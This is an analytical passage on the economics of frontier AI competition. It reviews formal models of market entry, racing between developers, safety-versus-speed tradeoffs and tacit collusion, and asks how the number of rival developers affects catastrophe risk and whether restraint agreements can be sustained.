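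Above all, an open-weight model doesn't have to come from a new developer. Google, OpenAI, Alibaba and Amazon all publish some weights, while xAI and Meta have kept their best recent models closed. The lag could stay at four months for years even if no new developers appeared.

### Keeping a newcomer's customers away

A new developer with a good model still has to find customers. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models how an incumbent can keep a customer through its choice of price and openness. The customer is a company that adapts a model to build its own product, such as a coding tool. In the first period, only the incumbent sells a model. It sets a high or low fee and decides how open to be, meaning how much documentation, software or model detail it publishes. In the second period, a newcomer offers another model at the low fee, and the customer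 picks the more profitable one.

Openness makes the incumbent's model cheaper to adapt, so the customer uses it more and pays more in fees. But the published material also makes the newcomer's model easier to adopt. On the other side, the customer learns how to work with the incumbent's model, and in the basic version of the theory that experience is useless with any other. If both developers charge the low fee in the second period, the customer stays when

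kQ₁ ≥ η₁

Q₁ is how much the customer adapted and used the incumbent's model in the first period, k is how much that experience saves the customer later, and η₁ (eta) is the incumbent's openness. That experience has to be worth at least as much as the published material that would help the customer switch.

The table applies the equations to one of the paper's numerical examples, with a high fee of 2.5, a low fee of 0.5 and a maximum openness of 1.5.

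| Value of experience (k) | Most profitable strategy | First fee | Openness | Customer's second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Harvest | 2.5 | 1.50 | Newcomer's |
| 0.20 | Defend | 2.5 | 0.33 | Incumbent's |
| 0.25 | Dominate | 0.5 | 1.29 | Incumbent's |

When experience is worth little, the incumbent charges as much as it can and lets the customer go. When experience is worth more, the incumbent can keep the customer just by publishing less. When it is worth more still, the incumbent cuts its fee, the customer uses the model heavily, and the incumbent can again be fairly open. An open incumbent may therefore have either given up the customer or locked it in. Forcing the incumbent to be completely open can backfire, because it may stop trying to keep the customer and raise its fee.

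The basic model assumes that the newcomer enters the market. An incumbent's ability to keep its customers deters entry only if the newcomer foresees that it will win too few of them to pay for its training, and so stays out, as in gwern's scenario of two incumbents. Prices in 2026 give a newcomer reason to worry. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol at one-fifth the price after scrapping Astra upgrade* describes an escalating price war between OpenAI and Anthropic, and in November Meta offered a model at $0.10 per million input tokens. A laboratory whose first model is half a year behind the frontier has to sell in this cheap part of the market.

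But the incumbents are also competing with one another, so the price cuts don't show that any of them is trying to keep newcomers out. The cuts are also expensive for a company like OpenAI, which had an operating loss of $12.3 billion in the second quarter. The theory also assumes that the rival models are about equally capable. A newcomer with a clearly better model could win customers despite their experience with the old one, and a developer with government backing might not need many customers.

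### How to tell whether entry has closed

Developers outside OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can show whether entry has closed, once they have had a training system as large as the leaders' for a year. If all of them fall further behind over two successive models, on tests they couldn't have trained for, then entry has closed even to those who can pay. The gap should be measured in points below the best model on the same day, because a lag in months may not grow even when the gap in points does. The absence of a new record-holder isn't enough to show that entry has closed, because newcomers may never have had the computing power to try.

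SpaceX and Meta are the nearest candidates. Thinking Machines will become one if it gets its gigawatt of computing capacity. SSI may become one after mid-2027, although even ten times its small amount of computing power could be too little. Meta closed most of a 14-point gap in a year, and Moonshot's lag at release shrank during 2026, but neither has completed this test. If any of these developers sets a record, that would show that new developers could still reach the frontier at that date. If none ever gets enough computing power to try, the barrier is cost, and entry could reopen when chips become cheaper or a government decides to pay.

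## How the number of rivals changes the incentive to rush

Each newcomer to the frontier adds a rival for the developers already there. How well developers can coordinate (premise 4) depends partly on how much each would gain by rushing without an agreement, since any agreement has to overcome that incentive.

In most formal models of this question, more rivals mean more danger. The reason differs between models, and it affects whether it matters if there are five developers or seven.

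### A race that one team wins

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents one of the simplest models of an AI race. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so a less able team can catch up by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

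A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A high µ means ability matters much more than cutting corners.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth se. The cost is an extra ε of disaster risk, but only in the one case in n where the team would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting when gain and cost are equal, which happens at

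s = µ/(en)

or at full safety if the formula gives more than 1. Here the gain from cutting corners doesn't depend on the number of teams, but the cost does. A team with six rivals will probably lose whatever it does, so it risks less by being careless.

In two other cases, the teams have more information. If each team knows its own capability but not its rivals', strong teams take more care than weak ones. If every team knows all the teams' capabilities, only the gap between the best team and the runner-up matters. The leader can maintain a safety level equal to that gap divided by e, because the runner-up then has too little to gain from taking bigger risks to overtake it.

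The table applies the paper's formulas for the average risk of disaster, with an enmity of 0.5.

| µ | What each team knows | 2 teams | 3 teams | 5 teams | 7 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | 0% | 33% | 60% | 71% |
| 1 | Its own capability | 56% | 63% | 72% | 78% |
| 1 | Everyone's capability | 42% | 53% | 67% | 75% |
| 4 | Nothing | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | Its own capability | 4.7% | 3.1% | 4.0% | 12.5% |
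| 4 | Everyone's capability | 12% | 17% | 27% | 34% |

Adding teams never lowers the danger when teams know nobody's capability or everybody's. It can when each team knows only its own, as in the fifth row, where three teams are safer than two. Each team becomes less careful as rivals join. With one rival, it takes full precautions if its capability is at least 1.5, but with two rivals it needs 2 and with four it needs 3. However, the winner is the best of a larger group, so it is less likely to be a weak team that skimps on precautions. The chance that every team falls below the threshold for full precautions is 14% with two teams, 12.5% with three, 24% with five and 100% with seven. Armstrong and colleagues report that adding teams can reduce the danger when µ is high, but their formula implies that the danger always rises again if enough teams join.

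The case where everyone knows everything is probably closest to AI today, because anyone can look up how rivals' released models score. In that case, extra teams add danger only because they tend to narrow the gap between the top two. A second developer a week behind the leader, as Anthropic was behind OpenAI on Epoch's June scale, therefore adds a lot of danger, while a seventh developer a year behind adds none. The number of teams is a poor proxy for how close the race is when anyone can measure the gap directly.

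Reducing enmity can also lower the risk as much as reducing the number of teams. When everyone knows everything and µ is smaller than the enmity e, the risk is 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)). Going from seven teams to five lowers n + 1 from 8 to 6, and reducing enmity by a quarter has the same effect. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) studied one way to reduce enmity, in which developers promise in advance to give away part of any enormous profit. If developers pledge half and value a dollar given to the chosen causes at 60 cents, the paper's formula implies that effective enmity falls by 37.5%, which makes seven teams as safe as four. The developers would have to trust the winner to pay.

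### A fixed pool of resources, split more ways

In the 2013 model, a new team takes no resources from the others, whereas AI developers compete for the same chips and researchers. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Spending on speed improves a firm's chance of building AGI first, while spending on safety delays AGI but lowers the risk of "doom", a catastrophe that hits every firm.

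When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, they spend more of it on speed and less on safety. The industry moves faster, and AGI is more likely to end in catastrophe. A merger between two developers could therefore reduce the risk even if the merged company kept all their chips.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical market size above which firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Below that size, a firm can expect to benefit from achieving AGI.

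An example with invented numbers shows how that can happen. Suppose the firm that builds working AGI gains 10, and every firm loses 20 if doom occurs. At a doom risk of 20%, winning the race is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average. At 40% it is worth 6 − 8 = −2, and a firm with no rivals would stop. But a firm that stays out while others race loses 8 on average, because it suffers from doom either way. If it joins and has a one in five chance of winning, it expects 6/5 − 8 = −6.8. So it joins, although all five firms would prefer that nobody built AGI. In this example, the critical market size is the number of firms at which the doom risk passes one third.

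In an interview with her school, UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda said that firms race "because other firms are racing". Her co-author Bueno de Mesquita added that a company might support regulation out of self-interest, since rules for everyone relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety. That would explain how a company's leaders can sincerely warn of catastrophe and ask for regulation in the same year that they invest billions. Their behaviour therefore doesn't prove that they are insincere, though they may be.

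The critical number of rivals needn't be large. Tan's *The Suicide Region* describes a race between just two countries, the United States and China. Both are speeding up their investment while acknowledging that AI could cause a global catastrophe. Each would suffer from the catastrophe no matter which of them deployed first, so that harm doesn't affect either country's choice between deploying now and waiting.

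The number of firms also affects what governments should do about chips. In the NBER model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but its effect on the risk of doom reverses at the critical market size. With few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer because the firms use some of them for safety. Limiting computing power could therefore raise the risk in a market of two firms and lower it in a market of seven. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. However, a regulator would struggle to tell whether a market was above or below the critical size, because that size depends on what firms privately believe about the prize and the danger.

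According to UChicago Harris, a new publicly funded project that put safety before speed could improve outcomes, partly by encouraging private developers to be more careful. In this model, a sixth developer whose aims differ from those of the other five can have the opposite effect from one that shares their aims.

### The price of a month's delay

The economist Gan (2026) quantifies the incentive to rush in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The model covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI automates machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of N laboratories chooses a fixed share of its computing power to spend on capability research for the whole period. Safety research always gets 5%, and the rest goes to serving customers.

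A catastrophe at any laboratory wipes out all of them. If they survive, each has a business worth B, and one also wins a prize Π (pi) for commercial leadership. A laboratory that arrives earlier is more likely to win the prize.

Delay makes the period safer because safety research continues in the meantime. Gan calls the hazard that one more month of delay would remove the value of a month. In the baseline it rises as laboratories put more into research, and each laboratory speeds up until the value of a month reaches a hurdle:

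Nr + κ(N − 1)Π/(Π + NB)

The monthly discount rate, r, is the share of its payoff's value that a laboratory loses when the payoff arrives a month later, and it is set at 0.25%. It is multiplied by N because a laboratory that waits alone removes only one Nth of the industry's hazard, so a month of waiting has to be N times as valuable to be worthwhile.

The rest of the formula describes the contest for the prize. Gan sets κ (kappa) at 0.075 per month, which means that a one-month head start improves a laboratory's odds against a rival by about 8%, and a one-year head start multiplies them by 2.5. N − 1 is the number of rivals from which a laboratory can take the prize. The fraction Π/(Π + NB) is the prize's share of everything the industry stands to gain. Gan assumes that the prize is worth three times an ordinary business, so this fraction is 3/5 with two laboratories, 1/2 with three and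 3/7 with four. The fraction shrinks as laboratories join, but more slowly than N − 1 grows.

| | Nr | Contest | Hurdle per month | Research share | Takeoff period | Catastrophe probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two laboratories | 0.50% | 4.5% | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three laboratories | 0.75% | 7.5% | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four laboratories | 1.00% | 9.6% | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
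| Common rule | 0.25% | 0 | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule in the last row sets the same research share for every laboratory, at the level that is best for them jointly. The contest term disappears because no laboratory can get ahead, and N disappears because they all slow down together. Even under this rule, the takeoff period is only about four times as long as with three racing laboratories, because computing power keeps growing and a slower laboratory has more of it when it reaches each later stage.

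With a single laboratory the formula also reduces to r, so that laboratory would go no faster than the common rule allows. The first rival therefore adds 47 percentage points of catastrophe risk, the second 22 and the third 6. Further rivals add nothing because, although the hurdle keeps rising, to 12.5% with five laboratories and about 15% with seven, the laboratories are already spending everything except the fixed 5% on research. In this model, the risk is therefore the same with five frontier developers as with seven.

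### What the calibration assumes

The 75% for three laboratories is an input to the model. Gan took it, the 18 months and the three companies from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan then assumed that laboratories would spend 50% on research and chose κ so that three racing laboratories would pick exactly that share. Gan presents all of this as an illustration, not an estimate. The model's own contribution is to show how the outcome changes when something else does, such as the number of laboratories.

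How far an early lead decides the market matters as much as whether there is a third developer. If a head start were half as decisive (half the κ), three laboratories would spend 8% on research and face a 49% risk, slightly less than two laboratories face in the baseline. κ is probably low if customers switch to whichever model is newest, and high if the leader can use its AI to speed up research and extend its lead.

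The results also depend on the assumed probability of catastrophe. When Gan starts from 25% and refits the model, three racing laboratories face a hurdle of 1.7% a month, which is about seven times the common rule's hurdle, compared with 33 times in the baseline. The common rule then lowers the risk from 25% to 3.8%. If the starting probability is below about 12%, no value of κ can produce that probability, because impatience and the shared hazard push laboratories past it even without a contest. Gan notes that median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5% to 10%, so a typical respondent would need a different account of the race.

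The weakest part of the argument about the number of laboratories is the baseline assumption that the industry's total hazard at a given research share stays the same however many laboratories there are. Under this assumption, adding a fourth laboratory makes each of the other three a quarter less dangerous, even though the fourth brings its own chips. Nearly all of the rise in the hurdle from 5.0% to 10.6% comes from this assumption.

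Gan also calculates the hurdle for the alternative case, in which each laboratory's hazard stays fixed at a third of the baseline total. The hurdle is then 7.5% for two laboratories, 8.3% for three, 8.0% for four and 7.5% for five, so each laboratory races hardest when there are three. With more than three, each laboratory has a smaller chance of the prize, so its ordinary business makes up more of what it would lose in a catastrophe. With seven, the hurdle would be about 6.5% and each laboratory would go slower still.

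The total risk nevertheless rises with every laboratory added, from one to five, in the cases Gan calculated. A group of two laboratories and a group of five have the same hurdle and so go at the same speed, but the group of five produces two and a half times the hazard. In this version, each developer beyond the third adds danger by being another place where something can go wrong, without making anyone rush. A merger that reduced the group from five to four would remove one source of danger but make the remaining four race slightly harder. This version seems more realistic to the extent that a catastrophe can start at any laboratory, and it gives little support to the idea that developers in larger groups rush more.

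Gan's model also differs from the NBER paper's in how a newcomer affects computing power. In Gan's model it adds to the industry's total, but in the NBER model it takes a share of what the others had. Over a year or two the supply of advanced chips is close to fixed, so a chip that SpaceX buys is one that Anthropic can't have, which fits the NBER model. Over a longer period, more buyers lead suppliers to build more factories, which fits Gan's. When a developer fails, the hazard it posed disappears in Gan's alternative version, whereas under a fixed pool the survivors get its chips.

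Finally, the laboratories in Gan's model choose one speed at the start and keep to it. So, unlike the two firms in a recent model by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, they can't punish a rival for speeding up or reward it for slowing down.

### When one laboratory slows down

If only one of Gan's three laboratories slows to the common rule's pace, cutting its research share to 0.06%, its rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, whereas it would fall to 6% if the rule bound all three. One laboratory's restraint thus achieves 27% of the full reduction. A milder limit of 10% on research, adopted by one laboratory alone, achieves a similar 30% of the reduction it would bring if all three observed it.

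Whether rivals slow down when one laboratory does depends on their number. Gan finds that when one of N laboratories slows down slightly, the others also slow down if Π/B, the value of the prize relative to that of an ordinary business, is greater than N(N − 2), and speed up if it is smaller. With two laboratories the threshold is zero, so the rival always slows down. With three it is 3, which equals the baseline ratio, so the rivals don't react. With five it is 15. With seven it is 35, so the prize would have to be worth more than 35 times an ordinary business for the other six to slow down.

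When one laboratory slows down, the others' odds of winning improve. A laboratory that already has an even chance then has less to gain from speed, while one with a one in seven chance has more. In the baseline, laboratories in groups of four or more are already at full speed, so they wouldn't react if a rival slowed down or sped up slightly.

The NBER model offers more support for being the first to slow down. As UChicago Harris summarizes it, a firm that can convincingly commit to more safety and less speed should lead its competitors to slow down too, possibly to everyone's benefit. Gan's model gives the same result for two laboratories. For larger groups, the result depends on the size of the prize, which nobody knows. A developer that slows down hoping others will follow therefore has better grounds for that hope if it has one serious rival than if it has six.

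In Gan's model, requiring more safety work reduces risk far more when combined with a speed limit. If every laboratory had to raise its safety share from 5% to 25%, the risk with three racing laboratories would fall only to 54%, because they would respond by raising their research share from 50% to 75%. Adding a common speed limit would reduce the risk to 4%. Gan therefore expects little slowing from the White House accord of September 2026, which provides for audits but does not limit each company's speed.

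### Publishing everything

In the same model, laboratories would stop racing without any agreement on speed if each published its capability findings immediately. They would all work from one shared frontier, so none could get ahead and the contest term would vanish. Extra research by one laboratory would bring everyone's arrival forward and add to the common hazard in the same proportion. Each laboratory would then weigh earlier arrival against added hazard as a common rule does, which reduces Nr to r. The average research share would be 0.06% with either three or seven laboratories.

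Armstrong and colleagues found that teams are safest when they know nothing about one another's capabilities. This seems to contradict Gan's result, but the two models involve different kinds of information. Armstrong's teams learn only how strong their rivals are, as they would from a leaderboard, whereas Gan's laboratories receive their rivals' actual methods, as they would from a full research paper. Frontier developers mostly publish their scores and keep their methods secret, which is close to the reverse of what the two models together imply they should do.

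Existing open-weight releases fall far short of Gan's condition. A developer that releases a model months after starting to use it keeps its head start for those months, and it can withhold any research it likes. Gan acknowledges both gaps, and also that published findings would reach foreign rivals, an effect Gan's model leaves out.

The model also leaves out funding, since its laboratories already have their computing power and customer revenue doesn't count. If a real developer had to publish everything at once, its investors might leave, and the race would slow partly for lack of money.

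### Developers that copy the winners

The developers in these models calculate their best strategy, but those in *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) imitate whoever has done well. A safe developer pays for precautions and works at speed 1, while an unsafe one works at a higher speed, s, but loses everything with probability p. The fastest developer wins a large prize, which unsafe developers share if they finish together.

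When the prize is close, the group as a whole does better by being safe if p is greater than 1 − 1/s. If cutting corners makes a developer 50% faster, that means a risk above 33%, however many developers there are. But safe conduct outcompetes unsafe conduct only if

p > 1 − 1/(N × H × s)

where H is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on up to 1/N. With the same 50% advantage in speed, the risk has to exceed 78% with two developers, 88% with three, 94% with five and 96% with seven. Between 33% and that threshold, everyone would be better off if all were safe, yet carelessness spreads. Han and colleagues explain that a larger group is more likely to include at least one careless developer, which then wins.

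As in Gan's baseline, the first few added developers cause most of the damage. The third developer raises the threshold by ten points, while the sixth and seventh together raise it by two. The agreement is some evidence for this pattern because the two models have little else in common. But the evidence is limited, since Han and colleagues draw their competitors from a population of 100 that copy one another, which is a poor match for an industry with seven members.

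The result also depends on the prize being near. If it is far off, developers depend on what they earn in the meantime, and taking precautions puts them at less of a disadvantage. Safe conduct can then spread even when everyone would be better off taking more risks.

### Waiting for a rival to go first

Competition can also make a company hold back. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that each decide whether to release a product now or test it for a period first. Releasing a product reveals whether it is safe, and the firm can then withdraw it if it is unsafe. If both products turn out to be safe, a firm that released first keeps more than half of the later market.

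An example with invented numbers shows when firms rush. A safe product earns 1 per period for a firm that has the market to itself, an unsafe one costs its maker 3, and 30% of products are unsafe. Testing finds every flaw, so a firm doesn't need to release early to learn whether its product is safe. A firm that releases first loses 0.2 on average in the first period (0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3), but if both products are safe, it later gets 90% of the market instead of half.

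If the two products are so alike that either both are safe or neither is, both are safe 70% of the time. The extra market share is then worth 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28, which is more than the loss, so both firms rush, though together they would earn more by waiting. If the risks are unrelated, both products are safe only 49% of the time, and the extra share is worth 0.196, slightly less than the loss. Each firm then prefers to wait if the other does. But if it expects the other to release, it does better by releasing too, because sharing the first period's market halves the expected loss. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by fear of missing out. As in the assurance game described earlier, reliable information about the other side could prevent the race.

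Similarity between products is a concern in AI because, in this theoretical model, it makes a premature release more likely. Distillation and the movement of staff between companies make AI systems more alike.

When testing is less reliable, a rival's release becomes the best available test. If the products are alike, each firm would rather the other release first and reveal whether the product is safe, so sometimes neither does, although both would profit from releasing. As the chance that a product is unsafe increases, firms go from releasing too early to waiting too long. Once the danger is great enough, they would wait even if they were acting together.

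Choi and colleagues don't vary the number of firms. A third firm would give the others another release to learn from, but also another competitor to lose customers to, so it could encourage them either to wait or to rush. The argument for waiting applies more to releases than to training, which a rival usually can't observe. It also requires a disaster that companies can survive and learn from, whereas the one that Gan's laboratories and the NBER paper's firms are racing toward would destroy them all.

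## How the number of rivals changes whether restraint can last

Most of the developers in those models choose only once. Real developers deal with one another for years, so each can make its restraint depend on what the others did before. This can sustain an agreement even if no court or regulator enforces it. A developer that speeds up gets ahead for a while, but then its rivals speed up too. Whether speeding up is worthwhile depends on the size of the temporary gain and how much the developer cares about what comes afterwards.

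### How patient the firms have to be

Economists first worked this out for prices. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003) starts with n firms that sell the same product at the same cost. The firms keep the price high and split a joint profit of 1 per period, so each gets 1/n. A firm that slightly undercuts the rest takes every customer and earns 1 for one period. The others then cut their prices to cost, and no firm makes a profit again.

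The discount factor, δ (delta), is what a profit of 1 in the next period is worth today. Sticking to the high price is therefore worth

(1/n) × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = 1/(n(1 − δ))

This is at least as much as the one-off gain of 1 when

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

The right-hand side is the critical discount factor, the minimum weight firms must put on the future for the agreement to be worth keeping. It rises with n because a firm that cheats has more rivals to take customers from and a smaller share of its own to lose.

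The effect is gentler when firms choose how much to produce and let the price adjust. A cheat's extra output lowers the price it gets, so it can't take the whole market. The punishment is also milder, because firms that go back to ordinary competition still make some profit. With a straight-line demand curve, cheating multiplies a firm's profit for one period by x = (n + 1)²/(4n), and the competition that follows divides it by x. The critical discount factor is then x/(x + 1), or

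(n + 1)²/((n + 1)² + 4n)

A period here is the time the others take to respond. The table also gives the longest response time at which restraint still pays, for firms that discount future profits at 30% a year.

| Firms | Critical factor, price competition | Longest response time | Critical factor, quantity competition | Longest response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 32 months | 0.53 | 29 months |
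| 3 | 0.67 | 19 months | 0.57 | 26 months |
| 5 | 0.80 | 10 months | 0.64 | 20 months |
| 7 | 0.86 | 7 months | 0.70 | 17 months |

Seven firms can sustain restraint under price competition if they notice cheating and respond within half a year. Going from five firms to seven shortens the time they have to do this by three months in both cases. These formulas imply that a larger group has to react faster, but not that seven firms are too many.

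Restraint is harder to sustain when firms have unequal shares. A firm with a share s of the profit needs a discount factor of at least 1 − s, so the smallest firm sets the requirement for the whole group. A developer with 5% of the market needs 0.95, the same as one of 20 equal firms, and its rivals would have to respond within about ten weeks. Ivaldi and colleagues warn that unequal shares usually reflect deeper differences in cost or quality. Those differences can also make the strongest firm hard to restrain, because weaker rivals can't do it much harm.

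The threat of entry makes restraint harder to sustain, much as an extra firm does. If there is a 50% chance in each period that a newcomer will wipe out that period's profit, two firms need a discount factor of 0.67, the same as three firms with no such threat. Growth makes restraint easier to sustain. In a market that doubles every period, the required discount factor halves, because firms have more future profit to lose.

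Meeting the threshold only makes restraint possible. Patient firms can also compete as hard as they like, and Ivaldi and colleagues note that theory doesn't predict which they will do.

### From prices to speed

The same basic comparison applies to AI. A developer that secretly speeds up gains something now but risks losing its rivals' restraint later, and speeding up is less attractive if rivals respond quickly. Unlike a price-cutter in the simplest theory, the developer can't take every customer overnight, so the gentler quantity formula is probably the better guide, as long as a small lead doesn't decide the whole contest.

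But a firm can reverse a price cut, whereas a developer that has trained a better model keeps it. The closest case in Ivaldi and colleagues' report is a firm building a factory in breach of an understanding to limit capacity. Rivals may then have to adapt to it. Such an understanding can't last if demand is constant and factories never wear out. It has a better chance if demand grows quickly or factories wear out, because firms have to keep building and rivals can punish a cheat in the next round. AI is closer to this second case, since demand has grown fast and the typical record-setting model has led for about seven weeks. Recursive self-improvement would change that, because the advantage from one breach could grow instead of fading.

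A price war used as punishment costs the sellers money but benefits their customers, whereas AI developers who punish a breach by racing endanger themselves and everyone else. The more dangerous they think racing is, the less credible their threat to race becomes, because they are less likely to carry it out.

Developers also need to know what they have agreed to, and a pace of research can't be stated as a number the way a price can. In *A Theory of Oligopoly*, Stigler (1964) used "directions of research" as his example of a subject on which rivals would struggle to find a common policy. A limit on training compute would be easier to define, though developers could still advance through better algorithms.

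### Noticing a secret speed-up

The formulas so far assume that everybody eventually sees any breach. Stigler argued that the main problem for a group of colluding firms is telling a secret price cut from ordinary luck. A firm that loses customers to a rival may have been cheated, or the customers may just have wanted a change. So a cheating firm can take a few customers from each rival without arousing suspicion, and the more rivals it has, the more customers it can take in total.

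Under his formula, a firm can gain more sales by cheating undetected when the market has more firms. If there are 100 buyers and each has a 90% chance of returning to its usual seller, a cheating firm can raise its sales by about 4% in a market of two firms, 12% with three, 23% with five and 33% with seven. Rivals can reduce this gain by pooling what they know. With ten firms, it falls from about 50% to 29% if the other nine combine their records, although one of those nine may also be cheating.

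Repetition also makes cheating easier to detect. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares detecting it to playing a game with a die that may be loaded. A player who expects to lose 15 rounds in 50 might blame 20 losses on bad luck, but not 400 losses in 1,000 rounds. AI developers release only a few major models a year, so their rivals have few releases to judge by. A sudden jump in a competitor's scores could come from a secret training run, a good idea or a test that happened to suit the model.

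A large training run is hard to hide because many people know about it. If each of 100 people has a 1% chance of leaking the secret, there is a 63% chance it gets out, and with 1,000 people a leak is almost certain. Stigler used this calculation for secret discounts to many small buyers, but it applies equally well to engineers and chip suppliers. A better algorithm that only five researchers know about is much easier to keep secret.

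As the number of developers grows, it becomes harder to tell who broke an agreement, even when it is no harder to tell that someone did. A developer that sees signs of a breach it didn't commit knows who is responsible if it has only one rival, but has six suspects if there are seven developers. Green and Porter studied a similar problem in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984), where firms see only the market price, which can fall because somebody overproduced or because demand was weak. The firms can't single out a suspect, so they all go back to ordinary competition for a while whenever the price drops below an agreed level.

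In this model, no firm cheats, and every firm knows this. The firms must still respond to low prices with price wars, because otherwise cheating would be profitable. AI developers that relied on the same method would sometimes have to race after a false alarm, which would be far worse than a few months of low prices.

Larger groups can tolerate fewer of these false alarms. In a simple version that Ivaldi and colleagues describe, two very patient firms can sustain restraint if the chance of a false alarm permanently ending it is at most 50% per period. Extending their algebra to n firms gives a limit of 1/n, or about 14% for seven firms.

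The number of developers also matters if compliance depends partly on chance, for example on whether a developer's management changes. If each developer independently has a 95% chance of complying, the chance that all of them comply is 90% with two developers, 86% with three and 70% with seven. Each of the seven would need a 98.5% chance of complying for the group to match the group of two. Real developers watch one another, so their choices aren't independent, and they are more likely to comply together or stop complying together.

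### A race against a moving safety threshold

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026) applies this reasoning directly to the pace of AI. It models two firms that can change their speed at any moment, from a complete pause to a top speed. A safety threshold, which represents progress in safety research and in society's preparedness, rises at a steady rate below that top speed. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. When that firm is above it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's. Pacing means advancing exactly as fast as the threshold, and racing means advancing at top speed.

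The outcome depends on how dangerous it is to be above the threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that racing instead of pacing adds 20 percentage points a year to the growth of a firm's own profits, and that a rival's racing takes away ten. If both race, each comes out ten points ahead. In the simplest version, where the risk is the same at any distance above the threshold, there are three possibilities:

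- **Below 10% a year**, only racing can last. Each firm gains more from a joint race than it loses through the risk, so either would abandon an agreement to pace.
- **Between 10% and 20%**, both racing and pacing are stable. The firms would rather pace together, but neither can bring that about alone.
- **Above 20%**, perpetual racing breaks down and pacing survives. A firm in the lead would give up its full 20 points of growth for a while to avoid the danger, even if its rival kept racing.

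The middle case is the assurance game from the start of the report, played over time. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm with a small lead gets a payoff of 0.340 by slowing down until its rival catches up and then racing, and 0.345 by racing from the start. This small difference is enough to keep the race going if the leader expects the other firm to race whatever happens.

Pacing is easier to sustain if safety advances faster, because firms then give up less speed. It is also easier if the danger is greater or the firms are more patient. But the model's pacing strategy is hard on the leader, which has to wait while its rival catches up. The strategy also fails if capabilities are already too far above the threshold, because the firms would give up too much growth and remain in danger while they waited for safety to catch up. An agreement is therefore easier to start early.

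In the middle case, each firm can also pace as long as the other does and threaten to race forever after any breach. Fudenberg and Koh prove that this works whenever each firm does better when both pace than when both race. This condition is much weaker than the ones for prices because each firm sees the other's speed at once, so a firm that cheats has no time to profit.

That changes when firms can hide their progress. In another version of the model, rivals see a firm's new capabilities only when it deploys them, after a fixed lag. A firm that cheats can build a lead during the lag, and keeps it even if its rival then starts to race. The table applies the model's formula to the example above, with a discount rate of 30% and profits that grow by 10% a year under pacing.

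| Risk above the threshold, per year | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| 11% | 6 months |
| 12% | 13 months |
| 15% | 3 years |
| 18% | 7 years |

A few months of secrecy are thus fatal to pacing only when the danger is barely high enough to justify it. The formula may be too optimistic, however, because this version assumes that hidden models pose no danger until they are released. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that developers could shorten the lag by letting outside evaluators such as METR track their internal progress.

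The model has only two firms, so any conclusion about five or seven is an inference. If all firms could see each other's speed, the same threat should work in a larger group, provided that every member prefers joint pacing to joint racing. One member that thinks the risk is 8% when the others think it is 15% could prevent an agreement. If progress is hidden, a larger group also has more members that could be building a lead unseen. The number of firms therefore probably matters mainly because a larger group makes it harder to see what everyone is doing and to find terms that suit every member.

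### The last round

The main objection to all of this is that a race to build decisive AI may end, because the winner might gain so large an advantage that the losers could never punish the winner. In the last round there is no future cooperation to lose, so everyone cheats. If everyone expects that, nobody has a reason to hold back in the round before. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so the agreement fails.

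Restraint unravels this way only if developers know which round is the last. If a decisive breakthrough could end the race at any time, its probability affects restraint in the same way as the probability of a false alarm. Seven very patient developers could still restrain themselves if the chance of a breakthrough were below 14% per period, or about 46% a year if they responded to breaches within three months. Ivaldi and colleagues reach a similar result for two firms, either of which might make an innovation that drives the other out of business. But they assume that cheating on price doesn't change who makes the innovation. An AI developer that secretly speeds up does so partly to reach the breakthrough first, so the real limit must be lower.

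A shared disaster can restrain developers even when nobody can punish them. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) consider two firms that advance at full speed until they stop for good. At some point, the danger of going further outweighs the extra profit, even for a firm whose rival has already stopped. A firm that stops there knows that the other will see it and stop too. In this model, reasoning backwards from the end leads to restraint. Fudenberg and Koh note that the argument also works for more than two firms, since each stop leaves one fewer firm advancing, until the last stops out of self-interest.

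The argument holds only if firms can see one another stop and trust one another to be rational. If news of a stop travels too slowly, racing forever can become stable again, and disaster is then certain. The same happens if each firm thinks its rival is too likely never to stop. This distrust is a larger problem in a larger group. A developer that gives each rival a 5% chance of being reckless faces a 5% chance of a reckless rival in a group of two, but a 26% chance of at least one in a group of seven.

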